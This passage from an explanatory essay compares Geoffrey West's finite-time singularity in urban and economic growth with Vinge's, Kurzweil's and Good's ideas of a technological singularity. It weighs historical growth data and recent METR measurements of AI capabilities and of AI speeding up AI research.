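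The comparison is loose. Propane's heat capacity measures its response to a little more heat, and the energy in the propane stays finite throughout, whereas the population in West's equation becomes infinite. Second-order transitions are also smooth, so the term gives no reason to expect depopulation or collapse, which would be more like the abrupt drop in density when propane boils. West expects collapse because of his older argument from the growth equation, that resources run short before the infinite point.

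The analogy could be tested. As a fluid approaches a critical point, its density fluctuates more widely and takes longer to settle after a disturbance. Similar signs in population or economic data would be evidence that the anthroposphere is approaching a second-order transition, but West reports none in the abstract.

The abstract also sounds gloomier than the 2024 lecture. Carroll understood West to be saying that people could avoid the singularity by innovating ever faster, so the world was not necessarily heading for a phase transition. Carroll was more inclined to expect one, though not necessarily a disaster. The theory hasn't clearly changed between the two dates. In both versions uninterrupted growth leads to a singularity, and the word "potentially" in the abstract allows that it might be avoided. But Carroll's summary is more hopeful than West's earlier statements, in which innovation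 delays collapse but does not prevent it.

### Computers, AI and the next innovation

In the spring of 2020, West spoke with Michael Garfield on the Santa Fe Institute's podcast, in the episode *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*. He listed the computer and information technology with oil, the car and the telephone as paradigm shifts that reset the clock. To illustrate how the intervals between shifts are shrinking, he suggested twenty years from mainframe computers to laptops and perhaps fifteen from laptops to information technology, but admitted he was making up the numbers.

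In the same conversation West doubted that the internet would change society qualitatively. He argued that however people communicate, they have to be in a place that can house and support them. He also thought that video calls could not replace meeting in person. These doubts are consistent with his list of resets only if a reset is a fairly modest event. A reset leaves the growth equation in force, whereas Vinge's singularity would be a larger break.

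West suggested that the next paradigm shift might be driverless cars, then added, "Who in the hell knows." Driverless cars depend on machine learning, so this comes close to naming AI as the start of a new cycle, though West was talking about a single application, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Moments later he listed driverless cars, the iPhone and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as examples of gadgets that people wrongly equate with innovation.

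West's other comments in this area concern AI as a tool for science. According to a Ramapo College review of his book *Scale*, West supports the use of big data and AI but thinks they are unlikely to displace theory. In his 2018 slides, he warns that "mindless big data" is probably bad and even dangerous without a conceptual framework. Neither comment is about how machines more intelligent than people would affect economic growth.

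West does not call machine intelligence a new innovation cycle in any of these interviews, slides or lecture announcements, which date from 2017 to 2026. He may have done so elsewhere. Carroll's account does not rule out some discussion of AI in the 2024 lecture, and the texts from 2025 and 2026 are short publicity summaries.

If the telephone and the computer each reset the clock in West's theory, AI would seem able to do the same, because it also changes how people work and exchange ideas. Under that theory, though, AI would only delay the finite-time singularity, and the next innovation would have to come even sooner. That conclusion assumes that people continue to do the innovating. If machines took over innovation, as Good and Vinge expected, human sleep and human brains would no longer limit its pace, and West's equation has no separate term for machines that invent.

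West has looked to cultural and social innovation for a way off the treadmill. He told Garfield that he had become despondent about the treadmill until he realized that he was confusing innovation with technology. He gave Marxism as an example of an innovation that is not technological. He made the same argument in a 2024 interview with the podcast host Nate Hagens, which does not touch on AI. By then he held that the next paradigm shift must be social.

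West wants a social change in which people accept limited growth or none, whereas technological resets such as coal and computers allowed growth to continue. He asked both Domandi and Garfield's listeners to consider whether a society could stay inventive and keep its standard of living without growing, and said that nobody knows. His own theory gives grounds for doubt, because it traces growth to the way people interact. West told Garfield that the tendency to grow might be built into social networks.

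West cited the election of Donald Trump as evidence that a society can change quickly, because he believes it overturned long-standing norms of truthfulness and respect in less than a year. He imagined an equally charismatic leader who would appeal to people's better side and persuade them to give up endless growth, an idea he called a fantasy that lay outside his work as a scientist. Trump's election shows at most that political norms can shift fast, not that billions of people would accept an economy without growth.

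## Where the two ideas differ and what the evidence shows

West, Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about what is growing, why it grows and what happens in the end.

| | West | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Cities, and later all human activity | Intelligence | Computing power and the knowledge behind it |
| What drives it | Contact between people | Minds that create more intelligent minds | Technology that helps to build better technology |
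| Does a quantity become infinite? | Yes in the equation, but resources run short first | He gives no equation and predicts no infinity | No |
| What follows | Collapse, unless innovations come ever faster | A future that people today cannot predict | People merge with their machines |

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and places Kurzweil, Vinge and West under different ones. He puts Kurzweil under accelerating change and Vinge under a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He groups West with Didier Sornette, who also studied singularities in population and economic data, under "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises the rewards of growth but also makes the system less stable, until a crisis forces it to follow different dynamics.

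Infinite progress in a finite time is a separate entry on the list, and Sandberg knows of few people, if any, who find it plausible. West does not, because he treats the infinite point in his equation as a warning. He thinks a major innovation postpones the crisis, whereas Sornette and his co-author Anders Johansen argued that familiar kinds of new technology contribute to the singularity and so cannot prevent it.

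### Whether growth diverges

None of the three expects a real infinity, so the dispute is about whether growth follows a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil's theoretical case against such a curve can fail if his assumptions change slightly. His double exponential assumes that spending on computing grows at a fixed exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg asks why spending should not also rise with knowledge, since knowledge makes the economy richer. With even a little feedback of this kind, Kurzweil's own equation has a finite-time singularity. His argument about networks is just as sensitive to small changes. Moravec showed that squaring the logarithm in its growth equation, to give dx/dt = x(1 + (ln x)²), produces a singularity at t = π/2 if x starts at 1.

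Historical data are a better test. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population from the year 1 to 1958. They found that population was almost exactly proportional to 1/(t_c − t), with t_c at 13 November 2026. When that date passed, a little over eight billion people were alive.

The curve failed long before its final date. It implied that population would be growing by about 1.7% a year in 1968 and 14% a year in 2020. According to David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. People in most of the world had fewer children as they grew richer. West's 2007 equation does not account for this change, because it assumes that a city turns its whole surplus into more inhabitants.

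Economic output is a fairer test of West's later claims, which concern all human activity. Roodman's data start in 10,000 BCE, when he estimates that world output was $1.6 billion a year (four million people living on $400 each, in 1990 dollars), and end in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. His model lets the growth rate rise with output and adds random shocks, so each run produces a different history. Starting from 2019 output, he calculated a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

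Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own test is evidence against it. He fitted the model to the data before a given date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. The model therefore misses both the industrial revolution and the slower, steadier growth of recent decades.

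The economist Robin Hanson explained the same long history without a singularity. In his model, which Sandberg reviews, the economy has passed through three periods of exponential growth, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. The growth rate is steady within each period and jumps between them, which would explain why Roodman's model predicted nineteenth-century growth poorly. Hanson also tried a hyperbola, but it fitted the data less well.

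Roodman found a theoretical reason to take divergence seriously. Standard growth models stay stable because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. When Roodman let people in his model invest in technology as they invest in factories, output usually became infinite at a finite date. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output took off, exhausted the resources and crashed. West predicts the same sequence, although Roodman's model contains no cities or social networks.

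Kurzweil's milestones also fit a hyperbola. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) took 27 of them, from the origin of the Milky Way to the sequencing of the human genome. He measured the rate of change at each milestone as one divided by the number of years to the next. A hyperbola with a singularity in 2029 accounts for 99.9% of the variation in these rates, although Kurzweil calls the trend exponential. A hyperbola fitted to a list of events that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled from entirely different sources has its singularity in 2027.

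Korotayev does not expect a singularity on either date. He points out that population stopped following its hyperbolic curve some fifty years before the date of the curve's singularity, and he sees signs that technological and economic growth have also begun to slow. He therefore thinks the dates mark a shift from acceleration to long-term deceleration.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because a biased choice of events can also produce one. Suppose someone lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, only because recent events are easier to remember. The gaps halve each time, so the dates fit a hyperbola with its singularity in the present. Sandberg warns that such lists suffer from this kind of bias. Panov's own calculation, by a different method, put the singularity in 2004, about when he was compiling his list.

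### Human interaction or self-improving machines

World population and output have not accelerated in recent decades, but some measures of AI have. One is the time horizon, which METR, an organization that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In an update to its data, METR (2026) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the updated tasks, it has recently grown about tenfold a year, which means it doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast but are becoming harder to measure.

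Shortening doubling times lead to a singularity only if their sum is finite. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite three years from now. If the doublings instead take 3.6 months, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on, the sum has no limit and the horizon never becomes infinite, even though it grows much faster at first. The second series has the shorter doubling times until the 35th doubling, by which point a horizon that began at one hour would exceed a million years.

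METR's results give little more than two growth rates, so they can't distinguish between these cases. They also fit an exponential that became steeper once. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, and such a gain may not recur. METR also warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

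A model's time horizon becomes infinite once the model can complete at least half the tasks of every length. A reliable worker of limited ability might manage that, so even truly hyperbolic growth in time horizons would not mean infinite intelligence.

Horizons are also much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Models are also weak at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

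Growth in AI computing hardware has slowed. Josh You (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, a doubling time of less than five months. The slowdown may be a return to a more normal pace after the 2023 rush that followed ChatGPT. Newer chips also do more useful work than their raw power suggests. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But hardware sales show no sign of the shortening doubling times that a singularity needs.

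If models improve faster while hardware sales grow more slowly, part of the explanation may be that AI is speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an eleven-week study of this question by METR at the AI company Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest arithmetic, AI accounts for about two fifths of the company's current progress, and people and computing power account for the rest.

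This is the first step in Good's argument, and METR has measured it inside a leading laboratory. The measurement is rough: the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

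An intelligence explosion requires the acceleration of AI research to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson doubts that it necessarily will. For the acceleration to compound, more capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more effective research, and that research has to produce still better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. The second could still weaken if researchers, human or machine, have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

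These results show a second source of acceleration that West's theory leaves out. So far they do not contradict the theory, which concerns cities and economies where people do most of the innovating.

### One more reset or the end of the pattern

We can use West's growth equation to work out whether AI would begin another innovation cycle, though the conclusions are inferences and not West's own claims. The table uses the earlier example of a city that spends half its resources on maintenance, with a β of 1.15 and a singularity 92 years away. Each row changes one value and leaves the rest at their starting values.

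| Effect of AI | Change in the equation | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92 years |
| Everyone produces twice as much | Y₀ doubles | 38 years |
| A larger population brings greater gains | β rises to 1.25 | 55 years |
| Adding a worker costs a tenth as much | E falls by nine tenths | 9 years |

The last row shows the most distinctive effect of AI. People take about 20 years to become productive, whereas a company can copy a trained model almost immediately. The calculation counts machines as part of the population and assumes that each needs as much upkeep as a person. Machines that need less upkeep would bring the date closer still.

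All three changes bring the singularity nearer, whereas an innovation in West's account is supposed to postpone it. AI could postpone the singularity by lowering β. If an AI assistant gave people in a small town the advice and contacts that now require a large city, the advantage of size would shrink, and if that advantage vanished, there would be no singularity.

Machine researchers could produce a singularity even if the human population stayed the same. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled this case in 1985, as Sandberg describes. Once machines match human researchers, they join the research community. A larger community makes the price of computing fall faster, so the same spending buys more machine researchers. In the model, the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date. If the price of computing initially halves every four years and a year's spending is initially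 enough to double the community, the singularity comes in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about eleven. The two ideas of a singularity are therefore compatible, since Solomonoff's model combines growth that becomes infinite in finite time, as in West's theory, with machines that improve machines, as in Good's.

Whether real research would follow this path depends on how much each additional machine contributes. West's exponents come from human cities, so they can't be used to predict this. A thousand copies of one model might repeat each other's work, in which case doubling their number would less than double their output. Or they might share every discovery instantly and do better than any human team.

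Machine researchers would end the pattern West describes and weaken his warning of a "socio-economic heart attack", because the supply of innovations would no longer depend on how fast people work. But if new technologies arrived every few months, laws, schools and working lives would need to change as quickly, and the strain West fears could become worse.

West's other reason for expecting collapse also still applies. Faster innovation still uses resources, and in his equation a larger population at the start of a cycle makes the cycle shorter. Naudé (2026) estimates in a speculative economics paper, *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, that physical limits will end economic growth in less than 400 years, but within about 26 years of the invention of artificial superintelligence if it sets off a growth explosion. The exact figures are very uncertain, but faster growth does reach any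 fixed limit sooner.

Knowledge might keep growing after material consumption has stopped growing. Sandberg notes that physics allows a very large but finite amount of information to be stored. But machines need chips and electricity to produce knowledge, and shortages may already be developing. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.
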